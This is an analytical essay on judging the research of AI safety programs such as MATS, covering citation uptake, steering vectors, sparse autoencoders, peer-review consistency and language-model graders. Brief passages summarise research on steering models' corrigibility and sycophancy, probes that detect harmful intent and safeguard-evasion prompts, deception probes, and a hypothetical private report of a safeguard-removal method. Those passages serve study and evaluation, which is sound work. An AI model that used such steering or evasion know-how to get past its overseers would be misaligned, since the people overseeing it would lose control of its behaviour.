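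Evidence that other people used the work is expensive to collect. Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023) reports that the cost rose from £66 million for the REF's 2008 predecessor to £246 million in 2014 and £471 million in 2021, and attributes part of the first rise to the new impact requirement. Times Higher Education also reported that universities spent £141 million preparing impact statements in 2021. If all of that went on case studies, each one cost about £21,000. The funders have since reduced the case study requirements, and UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* estimates that this and other changes could save nearly £100 million.

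Critics also worry that the format favors effects that are easy to demonstrate. NCCPE, which promotes public engagement with research, reports a concern that panels rate engagement lower than other kinds of impact, such as economic impact. An alumnus who talked a regulator out of a bad rule would also struggle to demonstrate the effect, because the rule would not exist.

A good case study doesn't guarantee that the research was good either. In 2021 the underlying research had to be worth at least two stars, but for 2029 it only has to meet the REF's definition of research. NCCPE welcomes the change because the threshold excluded valuable local and applied work. The change also means a case study will be evidence only of the research's effect.

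Universities choose which cases to submit, so even 6,781 case studies don't show how often research gets used. A program that describes its three best examples should say how many projects it searched to find them. One page on each example, with a statement from someone who used the work, would give a funder most of what it needs and cost a small fraction of £21,000.

### From a steering paper to a standard method

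*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to change a language model's behavior without retraining it. MATS says the paper came out of Nina Panickssery's time there in summer 2023 and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology.

The method works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers take a multiple-choice question, attach the answer that shows the behavior they want and record the activations at that answer. They do the same with the opposite answer, and then average the differences over many questions:

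steering vector = average of (activations with target answer − activations with opposite answer)

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes should strengthen the behavior, and subtracting it should weaken it.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors on two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 50 new questions for each behavior. One behavior was corrigibility, or a model's willingness to accept changes to itself. In the larger model, the average probability of a corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. They acknowledged that better prompts might have matched some of the effects of steering.

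Other researchers built on this work. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) "extends the findings of" the paper by applying its method to models of three sizes. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes the method as effective across a range of behaviors but criticizes it for ignoring how much of the behavior a model already shows. By October 2026, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* called it the "standard recipe" for building a steering vector. Some papers cite the first author as Rimsky and others as Panickssery, so finding all the uses requires searching for both names. These papers are good evidence that researchers use the method as a tool, but they don't show that any company steers a released product with it.

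Meanwhile, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the method more widely, on 36 datasets, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. On average it pushed the model in the intended direction, but it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the individual questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The method worked best when the differences between paired activations all pointed roughly the same way, which suggests that some behaviors don't correspond to a single direction inside the model.

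*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a model's answers express a given concept. A language model graded each answer for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method, and fine-tuning (further training) came second. Averaging differences in activations, as Panickssery and colleagues had done, was among the best ways to detect a concept but a poor way to produce one. This makes the method look less useful, but it doesn't refute the earlier findings, because *AxBench* used different models and tasks from the original paper and steering can also be added on top of a prompt.

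*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that such results have dampened the early optimism about the method, but still builds on it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) studies how strongly researchers can apply the method before the model's general abilities suffer. An automatic classifier would probably count most of these papers as using the method, including those that mainly document its faults.

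### The rise and partial fall of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders had wider uptake and a sharper reversal. They belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of features, using only a few at a time. Its training balances two goals:

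loss = error in rebuilding the activations + α × total feature activity

A larger α makes the network use fewer features but rebuild the activations less accurately. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognizable thing.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found features that were on average easier to interpret than the model's own units or random directions. One feature, for example, responded only to apostrophes. They also reported that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made a small model much worse at predicting text.

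MATS deserves some of the credit for this work, but not all of it. Hoagy Cunningham, one of three authors who contributed equally, gives MATS as an affiliation, and according to the acknowledgments, the program helped him greatly. Other funders supported two of his four co-authors. The work also built on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues, and Sharkey is a co-author of this paper. MATS says its fellows "have helped develop" this line of research, which is a fair description.

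Large AI companies took up the method. A progress update from Google DeepMind lists scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its interpretability team's two main goals. In 2024, members of that team published an improved version in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues). Another MATS alumnus, Joseph Bloom, wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with sparse autoencoders, and now heads model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. At the end of 2024, an evaluator would have found evidence for almost every step of the ladder.

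In 2025 the same Google DeepMind team reported that it was moving away from sparse autoencoders. Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues had trained classifiers to spot users with harmful intentions and tested them on new kinds of prompts, including unfamiliar tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, was almost perfect. Classifiers based on sparse autoencoders did worse, especially on the new prompts. The team speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in sparse autoencoders. Some team members had worked to improve them, so they had little reason to want this result.

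Other tests gave similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simple classifiers brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recalled being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against. Sparse autoencoders were also not competitive in *AxBench*, even though it drew its concepts from labels of existing sparse autoencoder features, which might have been expected to help them.

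*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised a more basic doubt. It compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had part of the network fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. If random parts do nearly as well, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the network has found anything real. Cunningham and colleagues had also compared their features with random directions, but this was a harder test.

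Sparse autoencoders still have defenders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features using labeled examples and came close to the fine-tuning result on *AxBench*. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the method is weak for acting on known concepts but promising for discovering unknown ones. The Google DeepMind team had some success of that kind when a question-mark feature revealed that only the harmless prompts in its dataset contained questions. In a reply to the team, Sam Marks argued that its classifier test couldn't show whether sparse autoencoders break a model down correctly, since even a perfect breakdown might not beat a linear probe. But he agreed that anyone who had hoped the method would give a complete and accurate account of a model should now be much less hopeful.

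The 2023 paper still has merit as research because it was early, compared its method with several others, reported its limitations and released its code. The later results mainly lower estimates of how useful the method is. An evaluator in 2024 could easily have mistaken the field's hopes for results, because adoption by a leading lab looks like proof of value. It would have been safer to record the date and purpose of each use, whether the method beat a simpler one, and whether the users were still using it two years later.

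### Organizations that alumni founded

Some alumni start organizations to pursue a research agenda, which counts as uptake if other people join and fund them. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS in winter 2022–23, now runs Apollo Research, a technical AI safety organization in London. He says on MATS's website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the program let the founders get to know each other and see each other's research. A respondent to MATS's anonymous 2024 alumni survey made nearly the same claim, but this may be the same person, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

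Someone who founds an organization has persuaded funders to pay for an idea and colleagues to spend years on it, which takes more commitment from them than citing a paper. But funders may be backing the founder's energy or management skills, and they decide before most of the research exists.

The new organization may also have little to do with the founder's research in the program. During MATS, Hobbhahn wrote about how many data points a network can represent and about double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows. Apollo's existence isn't evidence that those posts were good. The connection is closer for Jesse Hoogland, who as a fellow became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organize two conferences that led to a research agenda on that subject, and now directs Timaeus, which pursues it. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for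 AI Policy, which does advocacy. Founding it belongs in a list of what alumni achieved, but it shows almost nothing about research quality.

Once an organization has published, its work is much better evidence than its founding. If a developer reports one of Apollo's tests in a system card, the developer has used the test, and the credit belongs to the people who designed it. An organization's staff can also weaken the case for an agenda its members helped start. Sharkey was at Apollo when he co-authored the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, and Apollo later found that linear probes were better at detecting deception.

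### When the work makes models more capable

Companies sometimes adopt safety research because it makes their products better. Suppose a fellow develops a way to find mistakes in a model's reasoning, and a company uses it to train a stronger coding model. People who think AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up may count this against the fellow. Others reply that a model that makes fewer mistakes is also safer, or that researchers need access to strong models to study their risks.

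Even the people doing the work can find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities work. In MATS's 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents said they were working on AI capabilities. MATS later explained that alumni on safety teams at large AI companies generally selected alignment, but some had also selected capabilities.

This kind of adoption is evidence that the fellow's research is good. A company that trains an expensive model with a method has a strong incentive to check that the method works, so it is probably sound and useful for that purpose. Whether the adoption made the world better off depends on views about AI progress that no measure of research quality can settle. An evaluator can record what each user did with the work and mark the uses that made models more capable. A funder who considers those uses harmful can then subtract them without repeating the search.

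## Having experts read and grade the work

A specialist who read Ana's paper and opened her code would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, which uptake wouldn't reveal. The most direct way to measure research quality is therefore an expert panel, in which several qualified people read and grade work independently. A panel can give a high grade to a sound paper that nobody has cited or used. But experts often disagree, so a panel needs enough readers to average out their differences.

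### How often two committees disagree

The best evidence on agreement comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs. They randomly picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, and 166 completed the process.

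| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 38%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. That share is based on fewer than 45 accepted papers per committee, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share is between 38% and a little over 60%.

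The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and didn't tell the committees about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% for random decisions. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the disagreement rate is 27%.

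Many of the disputed papers were close to the cutoff. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, the rate fell to 16.0%. In some more serious disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

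The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", and only 3 papers were on both lists. A program that advertises a fellow's spotlight therefore offers little evidence of quality beyond the acceptance itself. Co-authors who had written several of the submissions together also disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

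### Whether review scores predicted citations

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers for having many references. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared its reviewers' scores with how often the papers had been cited.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other good conferences, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

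That conclusion probably underrates the reviewers a little. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and such a narrow range weakens the correlation. Reviewers are also supposed to check soundness, which citations measure poorly. Still, the result is a reason to take a panel's low grades more seriously than small differences between its high ones.

Reviewers' confidence in their reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers were then more likely to cite. If so, a panel asked to grade research quality could easily reward clear writing instead.

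Cortes and Lawrence also warn against judging researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, especially early in their careers. One committee could accept an alumnus's only submission while another would reject it, and an employer would see only the decision of the committee that reviewed it.

### How many readers a panel needs

The average scores from the two committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Each average usually came from three or more reviewers, so a single reviewer's score is less reliable than these averages.

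Suppose that a share r of the variation in one reader's grades comes from real differences between papers, and the rest, 1 − r, comes from the reader. Then r is the reliability of a single reader. Averaging k independent readers leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k:

reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If averages of three reviewers have a reliability of 0.55 to 0.59, the formula gives about 0.3 for one reviewer. Starting from 0.3, more readers help as follows:

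| Readers per paper | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

Reaching 0.8 therefore takes ten readers: 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3/3.7 = 0.81.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated a higher r. They modeled each score as the sum of the paper's quality (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for leniency, about half the variation came from the paper. If r were 0.5, four readers would be enough to reach 0.8. But the averages of three reviewers should then have correlated at 0.75, well above the 0.55 observed in the experiment. The gap may exist because reviewers of the same paper discuss it with each other, which makes their scores more alike than independent scores would be, so it is safer to plan for an r of 0.3.

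If ten readers each spent three hours on each of 30 papers, the grading would take 900 hours. An evaluator needs ten readers per paper only to judge individual papers. To compare programs, it is better to spread the same effort over more papers. Suppose the true quality of papers has a standard deviation of one grade, and the panel has time for 90 readings. With ten readers for each of nine papers, the program's average grade would have a standard error of 0.37. With two readers for each of 45 papers, it would be 0.22. With one reader for each of 90 papers, it would be 0.19, but the evaluator couldn't tell how much readers disagree.

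### Setting up the panel

The panel should grade a random sample from the full list of alumni work, because a program that picks its own examples will pick its best. If few alumni have published, the panel can grade what each fellow had written by the end of the program, as Kidd suggested. Everyone has something to submit at that point, and the results arrive within weeks instead of years. But ten-week projects are often unfinished, so the panel should grade a sample of them again a year later.

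Before the readers see the work, someone else should remove the names of the authors, mentor and program, along with acknowledgments and links to code that would identify them. An anonymous copy of the code can go with the paper. AI safety is a small field and many papers are already online, so readers will recognize some of them. Asking readers which papers they recognized makes it possible to check whether those papers got higher grades. Nobody should grade work by a co-author, a fellow they mentored or someone they hope to hire.

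An average grade of 3.4 means little without a comparison, so the panel should also grade papers from other sources, such as another program, a conference's accepted and rejected submissions, and the same mentors' work without fellows. Every reader should get a mixture, so that one strict reader doesn't lower only one program's grades. Including a paper with a known error also helps, since readers who miss it probably aren't checking the others closely.

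NeurIPS gave its 2014 reviewers a ten-point scale with a description of each level. A 9, for example, meant that the paper was excellent and the reviewer would "fight for acceptance". The descriptions specified what the reviewer would do but combined several reasons for doing it. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers disagreed partly because they gave different weight to rigor, originality and significance, and recommend scoring each separately. The levels below separate soundness from importance, and a panel could add a column for originality.

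| Grade | Soundness | Importance, assuming the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An error makes the main claim false or unsupported | Nobody would need to do anything differently |
| 2 | A serious gap leaves the main claim in doubt | A few people on the same narrow problem should know it |
| 3 | The main claim holds, but more narrowly than stated | Most people working on this problem should use it |
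| 4 | The main claim holds as stated, with small gaps | People working on other problems should use it too |
| 5 | The authors also tested and ruled out the likeliest alternative explanations | AI companies or governments should change their plans |

Readers should submit their grades before they see anyone else's. Discussing a paper afterward seems to do little to increase overall agreement. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterward. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues, which found that panel discussion didn't make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable.

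Discussion is still useful for settling facts. If one reader discovers Ana's error, the other five should check it. Once they confirm it, the paper should get a 1 for soundness, even if five of the six original grades were 4s. The panel should also keep the original grades, because they show how often readers miss an error.

The panel should also publish how closely its readers agreed. The average correlation between pairs of readers estimates r, which the formula converts into the reliability of the panel's averages. Deadlines should include some extra time, because the 2014 reviews that arrived late were shorter and more generous, and the reviewers were less confident in them.

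### Scoring papers or choosing between them

Readers can also choose the better of two papers instead of scoring each one. A strict reader and a generous one may make the same choice even if their scores would differ by two points.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into a scale. It gives each paper a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of a reader preferring paper i to paper j is:

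P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A paper with a strength of 3 would beat a paper with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the weakest paper can have a strength of 1.

Suppose ten readers compare Ben's paper, Ana's paper and a typical conference paper, before anyone has found Ana's error.

| Choice | Readers who made it | Number the model expects |
|---|---|---|
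| Ben's over the conference paper | 8 of 10 | 7.5 |
| The conference paper over Ana's | 7 of 10 | 6.5 |
| Ben's over Ana's | 8 of 10 | 8.5 |

Ben's paper wins 16 comparisons, the conference paper 9 and Ana's 5. The best-fitting strengths make each paper's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A computer can find them by starting with equal strengths and adjusting them until the totals match. Here the strengths are about 5.6 for Ben's paper, 1.9 for the conference paper and 1 for Ana's. For Ben's paper, the expected number of wins is 10 × 5.6/7.5 + 10 × 5.6/6.6, or about 16.

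The model can rank two papers that nobody compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them. Thirty papers form 435 pairs, but a panel needs to compare only some of them. A reader who puts six papers in order settles 15 pairs. Those 15 choices provide less information than 15 choices by different readers, because one person's tastes affect them all.

A ranking doesn't show whether even the top paper is any good, which is another reason to include outside papers of a known standard. Asking readers to pick the better of two papers works better for importance than for soundness. Readers can fairly easily say which of two papers matters more, but it is hard to define what earns a paper a 3 for importance. Soundness is better graded against written levels, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on which paper it is compared with.

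### When experts disagree about what matters

Two AI safety researchers can agree that an experiment is sound but disagree about whether it was worth doing. One may think interpretability is the best hope of detecting a deceptive model, while the other thinks it will never be ready in time. Kidd has pointed out that people in the field even disagree about whether training models on human ratings of their answers, a standard method at AI companies, has helped or hurt safety.

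Adding readers doesn't solve this problem, because the average grade for importance still depends on how many of them favor each research agenda.

MATS faced this difficulty when it chose mentors for its winter 2024–25 program. According to MATS, 87 researchers applied and asked for about 223 fellows in total, but it expected to have room for only 80 fellows. It listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. These 12 came from AI companies, nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Each advisor rated applicants from 1 to 10, recommended how many fellows each should have, stated their confidence and declared any conflicts of interest. Most advisors rated only people in their own area, and the median applicant had ratings from four advisors.

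As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or higher. It also took some with averages between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly because its advisors as a group might be biased. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings.

Specialists are the right people to judge whether a method works, but they are less suitable as the only judges of whether the work is important, because they usually chose their field believing it matters. The ratings MATS collected don't distinguish between these two judgments. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control, which studies how to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they could do, but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker, or the advisors may have thought the field already had enough people. After an earlier cohort,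 MATS had announced that it wanted a smaller share of interpretability projects.

A panel can avoid this confusion by reporting soundness separately and splitting the importance grades by the readers' own field. Suppose three interpretability researchers and three control researchers grade three papers:

| Paper | Soundness | Importance: interpretability readers | Importance: control readers | Importance: all six |
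|---|---|---|---|---|
| New interpretability method | 4.2 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Ben's flaw in a safety test | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Ana's monitor | 1.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The interpretability method and Ben's paper have the same overall average for importance, but the readers agree only about Ben's. A funder who shares the control researchers' views can use only their column. Combining soundness and importance into one score would be even worse, because Ana's paper would get a middling 2.8 even though its main claim is false.

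Readers of the MATS post also debated whether advisors should be anonymous. One wrote that without names, outsiders had too little information to judge the process. MATS replied that anonymity made honest ratings easier, but later named ten of the twelve advisors with their consent. A panel can likewise publish its graders' names without revealing who graded which paper.

### What programs and funders already do

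MATS has had people other than mentors grade its fellows' work. In winter 2023–24, ten alumni graded the research plans that fellows wrote halfway through the program. They scored each plan out of 100, with up to 20 points for describing a risk from AI, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it and 40 for the planned work. The median score was 76. At the end of the program, fellows gave ten-minute talks, which the audience also scored out of 100, with up to 50 points for what the fellows had done, 30 for why they had done it and 20 for style. The average score was 86. Each talk received at least four evaluations, and the average was 15.

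MATS reasonably took the plan scores to show that most fellows could write and present a good research plan. The scores don't show that the research was good, because fellows wrote the plans before they had most of their results. The talks came later, but ten minutes is too short to check an experiment, and the audience included other fellows and MATS staff. Fifteen evaluations would be enough for a reliable average, but that average might measure how well someone presents rather than how good their research is.

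Later cohorts can't be compared on their plan scores either. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the grading criteria changed between cohorts and that the scores had almost no connection with publications. Regrading a few old plans under the new criteria would have allowed a rough comparison.

Funders may have done more. Kidd mentioned Coefficient Giving's unreleased investigations of MATS, and he expects that it also investigated its other large grantees. He also argued that these investigations could be better than an independent one, since few evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge AI safety work. Other people in the discussion replied that choosing between grants is different from measuring what a program achieved, and that publishing the assessments would let others check the reasoning.

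Both sides are partly right about expertise, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone in those investigations read and graded the fellows' research. A funder could clear this up without revealing anything about individuals by publishing how many papers its experts read, the criteria they used and the spread of grades.

### Language models as graders

Expert time is the main cost of a panel, so programs have a reason to try grading with language models. MATS already uses them to grade applicants. For its summer 2026 cohort, language models screened about 2,200 applicants and scored those who passed, and only the top 600 or so went on to apply to individual mentors.

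Mike Thelwall, who also led the comparison of citations with REF grades, and his colleagues ran the largest tests of language models as graders of published research. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) used scores that three versions of ChatGPT gave to 99,277 journal articles under the REF's grading instructions. The models received only titles and abstracts. Because the REF had destroyed its grades for individual articles, the study mostly compared the scores with the average grade of the department that submitted each article.

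According to Kousha and Thelwall, studies of this kind usually find that individual scores are wrong, because the models give three stars too often. The order of the scores is more useful, because it agrees moderately well with experts, and more closely than citations do, especially when researchers average several scores for each paper.

But the models may not be judging the research. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's scores match expert judgment better when it sees only the title and abstract than when it sees the full text. Those better scores can't come from checking the experiments, because ChatGPT didn't see them. A model that read only Ana's abstract would see her 95% success rate but not her mistake, which is visible only in her methods or code.

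Kousha and Thelwall also found signs that ChatGPT favors complicated writing. Among 9,602 articles in clinical medicine, average sentence length correlated at 0.27 with ChatGPT's scores but only 0.04 with departmental REF grades. Departmental averages blur the differences between articles, which explains some of the gap. But in a sample of 500 articles that Thelwall had graded himself, sentence length still correlated more with ChatGPT's scores (0.31) than with his (0.15). The study didn't test whether longer sentences cause higher scores. If they do, alumni could raise their grades by having an AI rewrite their abstracts.

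Smaller studies give mixed results. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, a 2026 study of 58 information science articles, found moderate agreement between ChatGPT and a department's own reviewers. ChatGPT gave higher scores when it had the full text, but agreement did not improve. The study suggests using language models to break ties or flag odd human grades, but not to replace reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.22 between models' and reviewers' scores. When two panels scored the same proposals, their scores agreed about twice as strongly with each other as with the models' scores.

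Results on conference papers are closer to what a training program needs. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had models review submissions to ICLR 2026. GPT-5's scores were much too high, but their rank correlation with the average human score was 0.60. Two human committees at NeurIPS 2021 agreed with each other about as closely. The comparison is rough because the conferences differ, but it suggests that GPT-5 could predict how reviewers rank papers about as well as a second committee could.

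How well AI grades papers depends heavily on the model. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear accepts. Two weaker models, reading only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than any in these studies, including GPT-5, and may be much better graders.

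Ten scores from a model aren't equivalent to scores from ten readers. The averaging formula works only if readers make independent mistakes, but in the grant study the models agreed with each other (0.34) more than with the reviewers. If all the models score long sentences higher, averaging won't remove that bias.

A safer use is to have a model search each paper and its code for possible errors and show where each one is, so a person can check it. A model might well detect that Ana's tuning and test files contain the same examples. The program can measure how well this works by including papers with known errors and recording how many of those errors the model finds and how many of its warnings are false.

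### Three recent works and a test of understanding

Employers have to judge researchers as well as their papers, and AI has made it harder to judge a researcher from a paper. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty to address this in hiring. Departments would consider any number of works from before July 2026 but at most three from then onward, chosen by the candidate. They would also test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly than before, for example through longer technical interviews or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the research at a board.

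Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, recommends the guidelines and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first. He doubts that other evidence is good enough, because authors will word their statements about AI carefully once departments use them to judge authors, and some recommendation letters now appear to be AI-generated. But when he was a department chair, he had candidates submit a single paper, and he isn't sure that anyone always read it.

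Some hiring committees and research funders already judge people by a few chosen works. Sophie Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on in Europe asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants by a small selection. Committees use the papers to assess past work and a research statement to estimate future work. However, only one or two of the jobs she applied for used this practice.

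Limiting each person to three papers removes the reward for splitting one finding into several papers. People who have written more papers still have an advantage, because someone with 20 can choose the best three. The limit also suits hiring better than program evaluation. An employer reasonably wants to see a candidate's best work, but a funder comparing two programs needs to know what their alumni usually produce, which requires a random sample of their work.

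A test of understanding can't be anonymous, so a panel should hold it only after the readers have submitted their grades for the written work. The panel should record the result in a separate column, since a paper can be correct even if its author can't explain it. It should also grade the answers, not the delivery. In an earlier post on Computational Complexity about STOC's author videos, Fortnow worried that judging papers by a recorded talk would hurt people who aren't native English speakers and could strengthen unconscious biases.

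The best questions are about decisions the paper doesn't explain. A panel might ask Ben which explanations for the flaw he ruled out before settling on his own, or what he would expect to find in a seventh model. Someone who did the work can usually answer from memory, even if a co-author or an AI system wrote most of the text.

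## Research that leaves little public trace

A panel can only grade work it can obtain. Nearly every public signal depends on legible output, which is work that an outsider can find and recognize as an achievement, such as a conference paper. Some good research never becomes legible because an employer keeps it private or the author thinks publishing it would be dangerous. Other good research takes a form that nobody counts, or improves a paper published under someone else's name.

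An alumnus whose research leaves little public trace looks the same in the data as one who has done nothing. Fellows therefore have a reason to pick projects that are easy to show. When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them in hiring rounds, 38% said it had given them "legible career capital" (*MATS alumni impact analysis*).

### Work that employers keep private

Alumni who join AI companies may do their best research there, but the company decides who sees it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and embargoed some it considered strategically sensitive for six months. The new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Researchers also said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's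 own models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025), so its report doesn't show how many papers the rules have stopped.

An embargo can distort a count of papers even when the window is the same for everyone. If an alumna finishes a paper four months after the program and the company then embargoes it for six months, the paper will appear in a count at 12 months but not in one at six. Withholding unfavorable results does more lasting damage, because the published papers make the company's models look better than they are and the researcher who found the problem gets no publication from the work.

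Outsiders can't check some research even when they know about it. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that employees of both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Even if a researcher published every detail of an experiment on such a model, nobody outside the company could repeat it. Government researchers who test models before release may report only to the developer and to officials.

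Paper counts, citations and public evidence of uptake are poor measures of research that leaves little public trace, and placement shows only that the person has a job. The research lead who supervised the work can still vouch for it. A team elsewhere in the organization that relied on the result is a better source, because it had a reason to check the result and did not help produce it.

### Dangerous results and negative results

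Suppose an alumnus finds an easy way to remove a model's safeguards and reports it privately to the developer, which fixes the weakness without announcing it. The finding will never have a citation or a public user. The developer's security team can confirm what it received and what it changed, and an outside specialist who agrees to keep the details secret can judge whether the result is sound. An evaluator should insist on hearing from at least one of them, because a researcher could also hide an unsound result by calling it too dangerous to publish.

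Negative results are usually safe to publish, but researchers may not think them worth writing up. An alumna might spend four months testing whether a promising training method makes models more honest and find that it doesn't. Her result could save several other teams the same four months, but she gets no credit for it in a paper count unless she writes it up and the paper is accepted. Colleagues who dropped a plan because of her result can vouch for its usefulness.

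It is hard to establish whether a null result is sound, because a bug can also make an experiment find nothing. MATS fellows' research plans can help, since they are a dated record of what each fellow set out to test. A specialist can then check from the code whether the experiment could have detected a real effect.

### Slow theory and unfamiliar ideas

A theorist may spend two years on a definition that other researchers only need later. A paper count at six or 12 months misses that work, and citations come even later. The closest large study of this problem covers novel research in other sciences, which early measures often miss too.

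Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed the citations of 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. To measure novelty, they looked in each paper's reference list for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more if the two journals had little in common, judging by which other journals earlier papers cited alongside each of them:

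novelty = sum of (1 − similarity of the two journals) over all new pairs

A 2001 paper explained how the epilepsy drug valproic acid acts on cells by connecting research on the drug with research on how cells switch genes on and off. Nine of the 861 pairs of journals it cited were new, while 89% of all papers had no new pairs. Its score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field, a level Wang and colleagues call highly novel.

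After adjusting for field, number of authors and number of references, Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited after 15 years. That raises the chance from roughly 1% to 1.6%, so nearly all highly novel papers were still outside the top 1%. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth.

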